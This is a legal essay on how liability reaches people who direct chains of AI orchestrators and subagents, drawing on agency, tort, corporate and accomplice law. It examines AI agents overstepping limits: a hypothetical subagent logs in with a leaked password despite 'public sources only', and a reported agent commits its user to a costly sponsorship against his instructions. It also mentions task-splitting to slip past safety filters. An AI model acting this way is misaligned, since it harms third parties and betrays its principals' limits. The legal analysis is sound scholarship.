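# Derivative and standalone accountability for people who direct chains of AI agents

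## How AI agents delegate, and the two places responsibility can attach

Suppose a person gives a task to an AI agent, which passes parts of it to other agents, and one of those does harm. The person might be accountable in two ways. Derivative accountability passes responsibility for the harmful agent's wrong up the chain to the person who gave the first instruction. Standalone accountability rests on the person's own conduct, meaning the instruction itself and the care taken in giving and supervising it, whether or not any agent did wrong. Often both apply to the same person for the same event, but sometimes only one does, partly because of what happens to an instruction after the person gives it.

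### From one instruction to many

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) uses "AI agent" for AI systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question about flights, an agent can open a browser and book one. The goals can be very loose. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify what methods the agent may use or whether it may hand work to other agents.

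AI agents hand work to other agents. An orchestrator is the agent that receives a person's instruction, divides the work and assigns the parts. A subagent is one that gets its task from another AI agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a financial report in *Distributional AGI Safety*. The orchestrator sends one subagent to search for market news and company filings. A second, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and a third, which can run code, works out the trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary. In the example, none of the four agents could have produced the report alone.

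The instructing person is the human or company at the top of the delegation chain, which is the sequence of assignments from that person down to the agent that acts. Each assignment is one hop. Chains lengthen because subagents can delegate too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes agents assigned to identify subtasks and give them to others, which amounts to "delegating the act of delegation itself". The agents can belong to different companies, and a firm in the middle of a chain may prefer not to tell its client whose agent did the work.

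When a person directs a chain of AI agents, their own words usually don't reach every agent in it. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, a subagent normally starts without the user's conversation or the files that the main agent has already read, according to *Create custom subagents*, a page of the tool's manual. Claude, the model that acts as orchestrator, writes a message summarising the task, and the subagent works from that message. Even when a user picks a subagent by name, the user's message still goes to Claude, which then writes the subagent's task. In its guide for programmers who build their own agents on the same software, Anthropic warns that this message is the only thing they can pass from parent to subagent, so it has to include any decision the subagent needs to know about.

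One exception is a "fork", a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far. Most subagents also load standing instruction files, which hold a user's or company's permanent rules, though two of the built-in subagents skip them. Most subagents therefore receive a limit in a standing file word for word, but an ordinary subagent receives a limit the user types into the conversation only if the orchestrator repeats it.

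Only the subagent's final message returns to its parent, and the parent may summarise that message before the user sees anything. By default, Claude Code lets subagents nest three layers deep (four hops, counting the user's own instruction) and lets 20 run at once, with no limit on the total over a session. Users can change the depth and concurrency limits. Claude decides when to create subagents and how many, so, as Anthropic puts it, "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents".

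Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, according to Anthropic's account of its own research system, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Early versions of that system created 50 subagents for simple queries. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a person could not feasibly foresee every situation and write it into the task. The orchestrator therefore often has little to work from, and AI agents fill in whatever the person left out.

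Even a small error of this kind, a mismatch between what the person wanted and what the orchestrator wrote, can pass down a long chain without any agent questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues explain this with an idea from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that for current AI systems this zone covers nearly everything that does not trip a safety filter. This is an argument by analogy with human organisations, so it does not show how often real chains go wrong this way.

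### The sales manager and the price list

Suppose a sales manager wants the prices that a rival charges its dealers. The manager types one request to an orchestrator, which splits it among three subagents. One reads the rival's website, another goes through trade magazines, and the third receives the message "find the current dealer price list and return it as a table". The third subagent, two hops below the manager, comes across a username and password for the rival's dealer portal, leaked on a web forum. It logs in, downloads the list and sends back a table. The manager sees the prices but never learns about the login.

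How we judge the manager depends a good deal on what the manager typed. If it was "public sources only", the orchestrator may have dropped those words when it wrote the subagent's task, or it may have passed them on and the subagent may have counted a password on an open forum as a public source. In a second case, the manager typed "I don't care how", and the same login followed. In a third, the manager had seen the leaked password and ordered the agent to use it, but the agent refused, so nobody logged in and the rival lost nothing.

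### Persons, liability and states of mind

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe obligations in law. Kolt takes the list from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law: individuals, organisations with that capacity, and government bodies. The sales manager is a legal person and so is the company that employs the manager, but an AI system is not. (A court might well treat the employer as the instructing person too, since the manager was doing the company's business. The example stays with the manager to keep things simple.)

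A single login can lead to both civil and criminal liability. In a civil case, the rival sues as the injured party, and a court may order the losing side to pay compensation or to stop using the price list. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, has to prove its case to a higher standard, and can punish anyone convicted.

Most serious crimes also have a mental element, a state of mind that the prosecutor must prove alongside the act. Under the basic offence in England's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, a person who makes a computer perform a function to get at data is guilty only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. Some other offences require only recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. Much civil liability requires even less. A defendant can be negligent without any bad intention, simply by failing to take the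 care that a reasonable person would take.

A delegation chain divides these ingredients between different parties. In the "public sources only" version, a subagent logged in, and the human at the top, a manager, neither intended the login nor knew of it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a difficulty of this sort in 2004 as a "responsibility gap". He was writing about machines that learn. Their makers and operators can no longer fully predict or control them, so it seems unfair to blame those people for what the machines do, and there is nobody else to blame.

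The "problem of many hands" is an older idea from the study of large organisations, where so many people contribute a little to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Tomašev and colleagues apply the phrase to large groups of AI agents. In later work on delegation, they add that it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect a human user to audit a subagent many steps down the chain.

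Both difficulties concern the login. A person still wrote the instruction, and a court can judge what that person did even if it cannot assess the subagent. So it matters a great deal whether a legal rule starts from the login or the instruction.

### Three ways to reach the person at the top

Lawyers have used the term "vicarious liability" for three different ways a court can hold one party liable for harm done by another. The High Court of Australia distinguished them in 2024, when it decided whether a Catholic diocese was liable for sexual abuse by a priest. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Bird v DP (a pseudonym) [2024] HCA 41* (2024), a note on the judgment, the majority thought the term fitted only one of the three.

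A court can treat an act as the defendant's own if somebody did it for the defendant with the defendant's express, implied or apparent authority. This is called attribution. In the price-list case, the court would treat the manager as the one who logged in. James Edelman, one of the majority judges, has described the same technique for companies in his own writing. An officer's act, and any accompanying state of mind, become the company's "whether or not the officer or employee is liable".

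Attributing liability, by contrast, leaves the act with the wrongdoer but extends liability for it to somebody else. An everyday example is an employer who pays for an employee's careless driving on a delivery round. Kiefel (2017), in *Vicarious liability in tort*, a speech she gave as Chief Justice of Australia, calls this something of an anomaly, because A has to pay B for an injury that C caused, although A was not at fault. The majority in the diocese case regarded this as vicarious liability in the proper sense, which presupposes that C is liable.

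Alternatively, the court can find that the defendant personally did wrong. This is the ordinary basis for liability in tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Goudkamp and Plunkett (2017), in *Vicarious liability in Australia*, say that a defendant is generally liable only for personally breaching an obligation to the claimant, and they treat vicarious liability as the exception. A manager who orders an unlawful login has done wrong whatever the agent does next, and a manager who deploys agents without reasonable care may have done wrong too.

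Derivative accountability covers the attribution of acts and the attribution of liability, since both begin with something the agent did. Standalone accountability is the finding of personal wrong. The "non-delegable duty" has features of both, though the Australian majority classed it as direct liability. It binds a defendant who has taken on a particular responsibility to ensure that care is taken. The duty is the defendant's own, but someone else's carelessness can breach it.

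The words "primary" and "secondary" don't reliably distinguish standalone from derivative accountability. Gabison and Xian, who write mainly about US law, call a principal's liability primary when it rests on negligent hiring or supervision, and secondary when it is vicarious. That usage matches the two designs quite well. But the Australian majority also used "primary" for the attribution of an agent's act, which is plainly derivative in the sense that matters for a delegation chain, because if no agent logs in, there is no login to attribute to anybody.

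### Four combinations of instruction and act

Both the instruction and the agents' later acts can be lawful or wrongful. In the table below, a "wrongful act" by an agent is one that would be wrongful if a human did it. This definition leaves open whether the law can treat an AI agent as a wrongdoer.

| Combination | In the price-list case | Derivative accountability | Standalone accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
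| Wrongful instruction, wrongful act | The manager orders the login and the subagent logs in | Reaches the manager | Reaches the manager |
| Wrongful instruction, no wrongful act | The manager orders the login and the agent refuses | Has no wrong to carry up | Reaches the manager if giving the order is itself an offence |
| Lawful instruction, wrongful act | The manager writes "public sources only" and the subagent logs in anyway | Reaches the manager if the login counts as a wrong | Reaches the manager only for carelessness |
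| Lawful instruction, harm only from many harmless acts together | Hundreds of subagents each look up a few prices on the rival's public website, and together they overload it | Has no single wrong to carry up | Reaches the manager only for carelessness |

When the manager orders the login and the login happens, the choice between derivative and standalone accountability mainly changes what the other side has to prove. Under derivative accountability, it must trace the login back up the chain to the manager, while under standalone accountability, proving the instruction may be enough.

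The refused order is mostly a matter for criminal law, because the rival has lost nothing and so has little to sue for. Tomašev and colleagues describe a less obvious case of the same kind, in which adversaries split an illicit plan into harmless-looking tasks so that no agent sees anything to object to. The harmful purpose emerges only when the results are combined. The instruction behind the tasks is still wrongful from the start, unlike in the case of the overloaded website, where the manager wanted only a list of public prices.

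If the manager's instruction was "public sources only", the results of the two designs are reversed. Derivative accountability can hold the manager responsible for something the manager expressly ruled out, which is hard on the manager but good for the rival. Standalone accountability doesn't hold a careful manager responsible, so the rival may bear the loss. If the manager was careful and the harm came only from the sum of many harmless acts, neither design seems at first sight to hold anyone responsible.

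"I don't care how" does not clearly belong in any row. A manager who typed it knowing that agents sometimes pick up leaked passwords was arguably reckless, and the instruction itself starts to look wrongful. Another manager might have meant only that the agents could search any websites. That instruction is lawful, though perhaps careless to give to a machine that will rewrite it for other machines. To tell the two managers apart, a court would need evidence of what each knew and what permissions the agents had.

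## How an agent's wrong passes up to the person in charge

Courts developed derivative accountability for human employees, agents and accomplices. The rules differ between these groups, but most require that someone commits a wrong, that this person has a recognised relationship to the defendant (such as employee to employer), and that the wrong has some link to the task the defendant gave them. For example, an employer is liable if a delivery driver carelessly causes an accident on the delivery round, but not if the driver causes one on holiday.

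These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. According to a US textbook by Kleinberger (2011), a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Whether it can commit a wrong is a separate question. But if a rule would not hold the person at the top of a chain of humans accountable, it is unlikely to do so for a chain of AI agents, so the human case is the place to start.

### Actual and apparent authority

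The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent with authority can change the principal's legal position even when no one has done anything wrong. For example, when the agent signs a contract, the law treats the signature as the principal's.

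An agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it. An assistant who is told "book me the usual hotel" has actual authority to pay the usual price and probably a little more, but not to take a suite for a month.

Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, suggests how courts might apply this to AI agents. A user's command or permission settings could show express authority. Implied authority might arise if a user has repeatedly let the agent do some kind of task without stepping in, even if the user didn't mean to widen the agent's authority.

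Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes the actor has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. If a shop puts someone behind the till, customers can assume this person may sell the goods at the marked price. A private instruction to the cashier doesn't affect customers who have no reason to know about it. The cashier's own claims don't create apparent authority, and neither would an AI agent's statement that it may spend $50,000, unless the principal had done something to support it.

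In the price-list case, the instruction "public sources only" limits the agents' actual authority even if no outsider sees it. Apparent authority matters little to the login, because the rival didn't rely on any belief about who had authorised the subagent. It matters much more when an agent makes promises to people.

### Approving the act afterwards

A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act after it has happened, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes it as a one-sided expression of assent by the principal, who is then bound as if the agent had had actual authority all along. (DeMott was the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter.)

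The assent doesn't have to be explicit. Harris reviews fifteen US Supreme Court cases in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* and concludes that a principal who knows the material facts can ratify an act by approving it, trying to take advantage of it, or waiting too long to object. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, is stricter because it requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, which is hard to reconcile with mere delay.

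Ratification requires knowledge on either view. The sales manager who uses the rival's prices without learning of the login has not ratified it. If the manager reads the execution log a week later, sees the leaked password and keeps using the prices, the argument for ratification becomes much stronger.

### Employees, frolics and contractors

Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer didn't authorise or approve it. An employee acts within that scope when doing assigned work or something else under the employer's control. The employee leaves it by starting an "independent course of conduct" that is not meant to serve any purpose of the employer.

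Justice Horton (2024), in *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC*, applied this test for Maine's highest court. A McDonald's drive-through worker served two customers and soon afterwards shouted a racial slur at them in the car park. He was at work and under his employer's control, but the court held that the employer was not liable because the slur was independent of his job.

The Restatement's official comments, which Horton quotes, draw finer distinctions. Suppose a restaurant manager loses his temper while handling a complaint and slams his fist into a stack of plastic trays, one of which injures the customer. The restaurant is liable, because handling complaints was his job. The restaurant isn't liable if he follows the customer into the car park and attacks him there.

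Carelessness or disobedience alone does not take an employee outside the scope of employment. If a human researcher had used the leaked password, the instruction "public sources only" would probably not have protected the company, because the researcher would have broken it while doing assigned research for the company's benefit. The employer's precautions can still matter. Horton relied on the restaurant's zero-tolerance policy, its training and the absence of earlier complaints as evidence that the slur could not have served the employer's interests.

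Lawyers call a complete departure from the job a "frolic", after an English judge's remark in 1834 about a servant on "a frolic of his own". An employer is liable for a small deviation, called a "detour", but not for a frolic. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares frolics with "autonomous drift", in which an AI agent changes its own goals without checking with the user. One example, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually moves towards encouraging self-harm although the user never asked it to. Yao argues that the user is not responsible for such drift, and that the developer should be strictly liable for a defective design.

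An agent that uses unauthorised means to reach the user's goal is not on a frolic in this sense. Yao proposes that courts distinguish the two by checking the log for a chain of subgoals or tool calls that connects the user's objective to the harmful step. Courts would classify only that step rather than the whole incident, because an agent can begin on its task and drift later.

I think this test would make frolics rare in delegation chains.

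The subagent with the leaked password was still looking for the price list, and the log would record that. Whether a human employee is on a frolic depends on the employee's purpose, but an AI agent has no private errands, so the log has to take the place of purpose. That may not work well in a long chain, where each task can follow sensibly from the one before while the last has almost nothing to do with what the user wanted.

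Another limit is that a person who hires an independent contractor is ordinarily not liable for the contractor's torts, as Lumen Learning explains in a business-law text. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* contrasts a store clerk, typically an employee, with an electrician hired to fix the store's lights, typically a contractor. The clerk works as the owner instructs, while the electrician sets his own hours, brings his own tools and does the job as he sees fit.

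Yao groups AI agents that carry out a user's task with the electrician, because the user chooses the goal and the agent chooses the method. But under the Restatement, an agent counts as an employee if the principal has a right to control how the work is done, even if the principal doesn't use it. Users can often forbid particular tools, require approval before each step or stop the agent halfway through, which few people can do with an electrician. By that test, an AI agent seems closer to the clerk, and a user who doesn't supervise it still resembles an employer.

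### How companies acquire acts and states of mind

A company can act only through others, so criminal courts had to decide whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. US federal courts borrowed employer's liability from tort law, where it is called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v United States* (1909), a railway's traffic managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar shipper. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction under a statute that attributed such acts to the carrier, and saw no good reason not to hold a company responsible for its agents' knowledge and purposes as well.

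Lower courts extended the rule to federal crimes generally. A company is guilty if an employee or agent commits the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be quite junior, and it is not in itself a defence that the company had forbidden the act. In *United States v Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel purchasing agent threatened a supplier with a boycott although his superiors had told him not to. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction.

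It is harder to attribute to a company a state of mind that no single employee had. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew about the reporting rule and another knew about the withdrawals, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved that instruction.

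Other judges have resisted this "collective knowledge" theory. In a 2010 civil case against Science Applications International Corporation, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected it as a way to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. The Bank of New England decision can also be read more narrowly. The judges pooled the employees' knowledge of facts, but for wilfulness they looked to evidence such as the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. On that reading, a prosecutor cannot prove that a company had a guilty intention by combining the innocent intentions of its employees.

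The theory would matter a great deal for AI agents. One subagent may have the password, another may have read that the dealer portal is private, and the orchestrator may have been told to use public sources. Together, this information would show that the login was unauthorised, even if no agent ever combined it. In civil law, what an agent knows in connection with its duties generally counts as the principal's knowledge in dealings with third parties, as a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes. A court would still have to decide whether data held by a program counts as such knowledge.

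English courts started from a much narrower rule. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, because the store manager had failed to check. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault was "another person's". The House of Lords held that the store manager counted as another person because he was not part of the company's "directing mind and will".

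This is the identification doctrine, which the High Court confirmed in a 2018 case against Barclays. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, there is no assumption that a director is the company's directing mind for all purposes. Prosecutors can use vicarious liability instead, but mainly for strict liability offences, which have no mental element to prove. The doctrine favoured large companies, where authority is so spread out that even a chief executive may not count as the directing mind.

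Parliament has now largely replaced it. A 2023 Act made organisations guilty of listed economic crimes committed by their senior managers. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since 29 June 2026, extends this to every offence. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation commits it too. A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in managing, or deciding how to manage, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities.

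The manager doesn't need authority to commit the crime itself. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) that the act only has to be of a type that the manager's job covers, as when a finance director lies about the accounts. A good compliance programme is no defence for the company, although it can be one to the offence of failing to prevent fraud. The company can be guilty even if it was the victim. Nobody knows yet how far courts will take this. According to Osborne Clarke, prosecutors had not brought any cases under the 2023 version by July 2026.

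Even the wider rule requires a human offender. "Individual" in an English statute normally means a human being, so an orchestrator that runs most of a company's purchasing is not a senior manager. If a regional sales director commits an offence by ordering the login, section 250 can attribute that offence to the company. It cannot do so if a subagent logs in against everybody's wishes, because no individual has committed an offence.

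### Accomplices

Accomplices, unlike employers, cannot be liable without fault, but their liability is also derivative because it depends on somebody else's crime. In England, the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 allows a court to try and punish anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an indictable offence as if they had committed it themselves. If the person encouraged does nothing, there is no offence for the accomplice to share in, though the encouragement may be a separate crime.

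The leading case on the accomplice's state of mind is *R v Jogee* (2016). Ameen Jogee had urged on his friend Mohammed Hirsi, who stabbed a man to death. Under the law at the time, Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part in a joint crime and foresaw that Hirsi might stab the man with the intention of causing serious harm. The UK Supreme Court held that courts had been wrong to treat foresight as enough since 1984. An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and must know any existing facts that make the conduct criminal. If the crime requires a particular intention, the accomplice must intend to help or encourage the offender to act with it. Foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer intention. A second jury later convicted Jogee of manslaughter instead of murder.

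Suppose the sales manager had typed "I don't care how" to a human researcher, who then used the leaked password. Foreseeing that a break-in was possible would not be enough to make the manager an accomplice. But *Jogee* allows for conditional intention, as when bank robbers hope nobody will resist but mean to shoot if somebody does. The manager could therefore be an accomplice if they wanted the researcher to use the leaked password if public sources weren't sufficient, but not if they had never thought about passwords.

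### Does a break in the chain protect everyone above it?

Employment and authority work differently in a long chain. An employer is directly liable for a worker's wrong, however many managers stand between them. If a labourer on a building site injures a passer-by, the company that employs the labourer is liable. The foreman who gave the order generally isn't, unless the foreman was personally at fault. If this rule were applied to AI agents that all work for one company, the number of hops wouldn't matter, and a court would ask only whether the acting subagent was doing the company's work. The rule would also make the sales manager's employer liable rather than the sales manager.

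Authority, by contrast, must pass down through each link in the chain. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. A properly appointed subagent is an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent, who is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

California's Civil Code has similar rules. Under section 2351, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent, in the middle of the chain, is not responsible to outsiders for the subagent's acts. Under section 2350, an agent who delegates without authority becomes the subagent's principal, and the original principal has no connection with the subagent.

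Under the authority rules, a break in the chain protects everyone above it. This is tolerable among humans, because the agent who delegated improperly takes the principal's place and the injured party can sue that agent. In a chain of AI agents, the one that takes the principal's place may be an orchestrator, which has no money and nobody can sue.

An AI agent's authority to delegate at all should usually be easy to show, so a break on that ground should be rare. Section 2349 of the same California code lets an agent delegate, unless the principal has forbidden it, when the act is purely mechanical, when delegating it is customary, when the principal has specially authorised the delegation, or when the subagent can lawfully do the act but the agent cannot. Someone who runs a tool like Claude Code, whose main agent creates subagents by default, would struggle to argue that delegation was forbidden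 or unusual.

The chain of authority is more likely to break over the content of the task. If the manager typed "public sources only", the orchestrator had authority to search only public sources and could not pass on more than that. It then told the subagent to "find the current dealer price list" and left out the limit. The subagent could reasonably believe that the orchestrator wanted the list from anywhere lawful, but it could hardly base a belief about the manager's wishes on words it never received. The chain therefore broke between the orchestrator and the subagent, and the manager did not authorise the login.

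If the orchestrator did repeat the limit but the subagent treated a password posted on an open forum as a public source, the task was within what the manager had passed down, and the dispute is about whether the subagent's reading was reasonable. Most people would say it wasn't, since a password is meant to keep the public out. The break comes one step later in the chain, but the manager is in the same position.

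Ratification can make up for a break in the chain of agency, but only for some of the people above it. In *Kristensen v Credit Payment Services* (2018), three lenders used two marketing companies to find customers. One of the marketing companies, Click Media, had hired AC Referral, which sent illegal text-message advertisements. A recipient sued all five companies, arguing that they had ratified the messages. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, disagreed. As the American Law Institute explains in a note on the case, a company cannot ratify the act of someone who was not its agent and did not claim to be, so the lenders could not have ratified the messages. AC Referral was Click Media's agent, but Click Media did not know that the messages were illegal, so it had not ratified them either.

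The companies in *Kristensen* resemble a delegation chain whose agents belong to different firms. The firm nearest the harm lacked the necessary knowledge, and the firms further up lacked the necessary relationship. Frankfurt Kurnit expects responsibility to become harder to assign as companies chain agents together across vendors and platforms.

### The Davos sponsorship

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who founded a very small technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent on the Tasklet platform to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent looked up and texted people connected with the event and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. It also agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. According to a New York Times report reprinted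 in The Star's *AI agents* (2026), the organisers threatened to bar Heyneman when he told them he could not pay. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

It makes no difference here whether the agent is software or a person. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid solely because an "electronic agent" made it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that this leaves courts to decide when attribution is appropriate. A dispute with organisers in Switzerland might well come under Swiss law, but the US rules show that the difficulty would be attribution.

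Heyneman probably did not give the agent actual authority for the sponsorship. He wanted a speech, or at least some meetings, and the sponsorship went against what he had told the agent. A request to arrange something can imply permission for small expenses, but 24,000 francs is a lot for a tiny company. His exact wording would matter, though. Andrew Lee, Tasklet's founder, told CBS News that problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. If Heyneman had also told the agent to do whatever it took, he would have had a weaker case that he didn't authorize the sponsorship.

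To establish apparent authority, the organisers would need to show that Heyneman's own conduct led them to believe the agent had authority. He had set the agent up to contact people on his behalf, and an organiser might reasonably conclude that it could also agree terms. But permission to send messages does not obviously include permission to buy a sponsorship, and a careful seller might ask for confirmation of a five-figure sum.

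The businessman may also have thought he was texting Heyneman himself, in which case he would have had no belief about any agent's authority. Section 2.05 of the Restatement might still help the organisers, because it covers a person who carelessly causes someone else to believe that a transaction is on the first person's account. But the organisers would have to show that they justifiably relied on that belief and suffered a loss as a result, for example by turning away another sponsor.

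Heyneman doesn't seem to have ratified the deal either. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and he paid a much smaller sum to attend. "I can't pay" is a weaker objection than "my agent had no right to agree to this", and a long silence would have risked ratifying the deal. Had he accepted the sponsor's benefits knowing the terms, he would probably have ratified the whole agreement, since a principal cannot accept the benefits of a deal and reject its obligations.

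Yao also uses the Davos case, and does not class it as a frolic because the sponsorship, though unauthorised, was a means to the access Heyneman wanted. Yao instead treats the agent as an independent contractor, so Heyneman's liability would depend on whether he controlled or knowingly approved the means. The developer might be liable for letting the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

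This division of blame is sensible, but it doesn't determine whether Heyneman owed the 24,000 francs, because the contractor rule covers liability for torts and the organisers' claim would have been for breach of contract. A contractor with authority can bind a client to a contract. A lawyer in private practice, for example, is not the client's employee but can settle a case on the client's behalf.

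Heyneman's case involved only one agent. If that agent had passed the negotiation to a subagent with the message "secure a speaking slot", Heyneman's instructions would have been one step further from the deal, and it would have been even harder to show that he actually authorised it. The organisers' argument from apparent authority would hardly have changed, because it depends on what Heyneman led them to believe, not on how many agents were involved in sending the text messages.

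## When the acting agent cannot legally do wrong

The main objection to derivative accountability for AI is that a subagent commits no legal wrong that could be attributed to the people directing it. It is not a legal person, so it owes nobody a duty, and the law does not recognise it as capable of a guilty mind. By contrast, if a human researcher had used the leaked password to enter the rival's dealer portal, the rival could have based a claim against the employer on the researcher's wrong.

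The objection gained a good deal of support in England in July 2026, when the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on harm that AI causes without anybody intending it. The taskforce explains how English law applies to new technology and is chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce reasoned that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable for the harm. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. The statement does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive.

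An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human who misuses AI. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that the drafters consulted, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that the analysis is then the same as for any other mistake by staff. In the price-list case, the company would be liable if the sales manager directed the agents carelessly. If the manager took proper care, there would be no human wrong for which the company could be vicariously liable.

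The position in the United States is similar. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes an official comment to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an ...". The drafters class programs, "at present", as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", much like animals or inanimate objects. Powell thinks the drafters had in mind programs that simply follow their programming, and would treat as persons any systems that can handle unexpected events.

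*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a principal who wants to avoid liability typically argues either that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its limits. When the agent is software, the principal can always make the first argument.

Delegation makes it harder for the injured party to hold anyone liable. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owners cannot sue the ScraperBots or CreatorBot, and the user can say that the request was lawful and had nothing to do with copying. Lawyers have proposed several ways around this problem, which differ widely in the cases they cover.

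### Attributing the act without the wrong

Roman law made masters liable for deals made by the people they enslaved, even though enslaved people had no legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang describe two of the rules. A master who had ordered a deal was liable in full. If the deal concerned the *peculium*, a fund that the master had given the enslaved person to manage, the master was liable only up to the value of the fund. Under similar rules, Sebastian Heyneman would have owed the whole Davos sponsorship fee if he had ordered the sponsorship, and otherwise no more than the budget he had given his agent.

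English courts have also held an employer liable when the injured person could not sue the wrongdoer. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a husband and wife worked for the same employer, and the husband's carelessness injured the wife. At that time a wife could not sue her husband for negligence, but the Court of Appeal still held the employer liable. The case is only a partial analogy for a subagent, because the husband had failed to take care and was protected only by a rule about marriage, while a subagent has no duty of care to breach.

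Section 7.04 of the Restatement goes further. It makes a principal liable to a third party for an agent's conduct that the principal authorised or ratified. The conduct must either be tortious (section 7.04(1)) or be something that would make the principal liable in tort if the principal had done it (section 7.04(2)).

Suppose a homeowner knows that the roof leaks and tells an estate agent to assure buyers that it is sound. The estate agent believes this and repeats it. The estate agent has not committed deceit, which requires knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is true. But the homeowner would have committed deceit by saying the same thing in person, so the homeowner is liable.

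Section 7.04(2) therefore answers the objection that software can't do wrong, at least for authorised acts. If the sales manager orders the login and the subagent logs in, a court only has to ask whether the manager would be liable for logging in personally. The section refers to an "agent", and a program isn't one according to the Restatement's own comment, but this hardly helps the manager. If the program is only an instrument, using it to log in is the manager's own act, and the rival doesn't need agency law.

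Section 7.04(2) requires authority or ratification, and both are missing if the manager typed "public sources only" and never learned of the login. Section 7.07, which makes employers liable for disobedient employees, does not require authority, but it does require "a tort committed by its employee" and has no alternative like section 7.04(2). So attributing the act to the manager works mainly where the manager's instruction was itself wrongful, and in those cases standalone accountability would usually reach the manager anyway. Attribution doesn't help with the disobedient subagent, where a derivative rule would add most.

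"I don't care how" falls in between. An agent with broad instructions has broad implied authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that a principal may regret giving so much discretion but must still answer for what the agent reasonably does with it. A human researcher would not usually take "I don't care how" as permission to break the law, but it would be different if the manager had praised earlier logins of the same kind.

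### Crimes through an innocent agent

Under an old rule of criminal law, a person who commits a crime through an innocent agent, one who doesn't know what they are doing, counts as the perpetrator. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who compared the innocent agent to "a puppet".

In the sixteenth-century case of *Saunders and Archer*, John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The wife did not know about the poison and was not guilty of murder, but Saunders was. He had intended to kill his wife, not the child, but the court transferred that intention to the child.

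*R v Cogan and Leak* (1976) is harder to classify. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife. Leak knew that she did not consent, but Cogan may have believed that she did. A jury convicted Cogan, but the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because of that possible belief. The court upheld Leak's conviction, reasoning that he had procured the offence even if Cogan lacked a guilty mind. (Krook writes incorrectly that prosecutors did not charge Cogan.)

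A subagent that follows an order to log in resembles the wife with the apple, because it performs the act without a guilty mind. But both innocent agents in these cases were human, and whether the rule extends to software may depend on how a legislature worded it.

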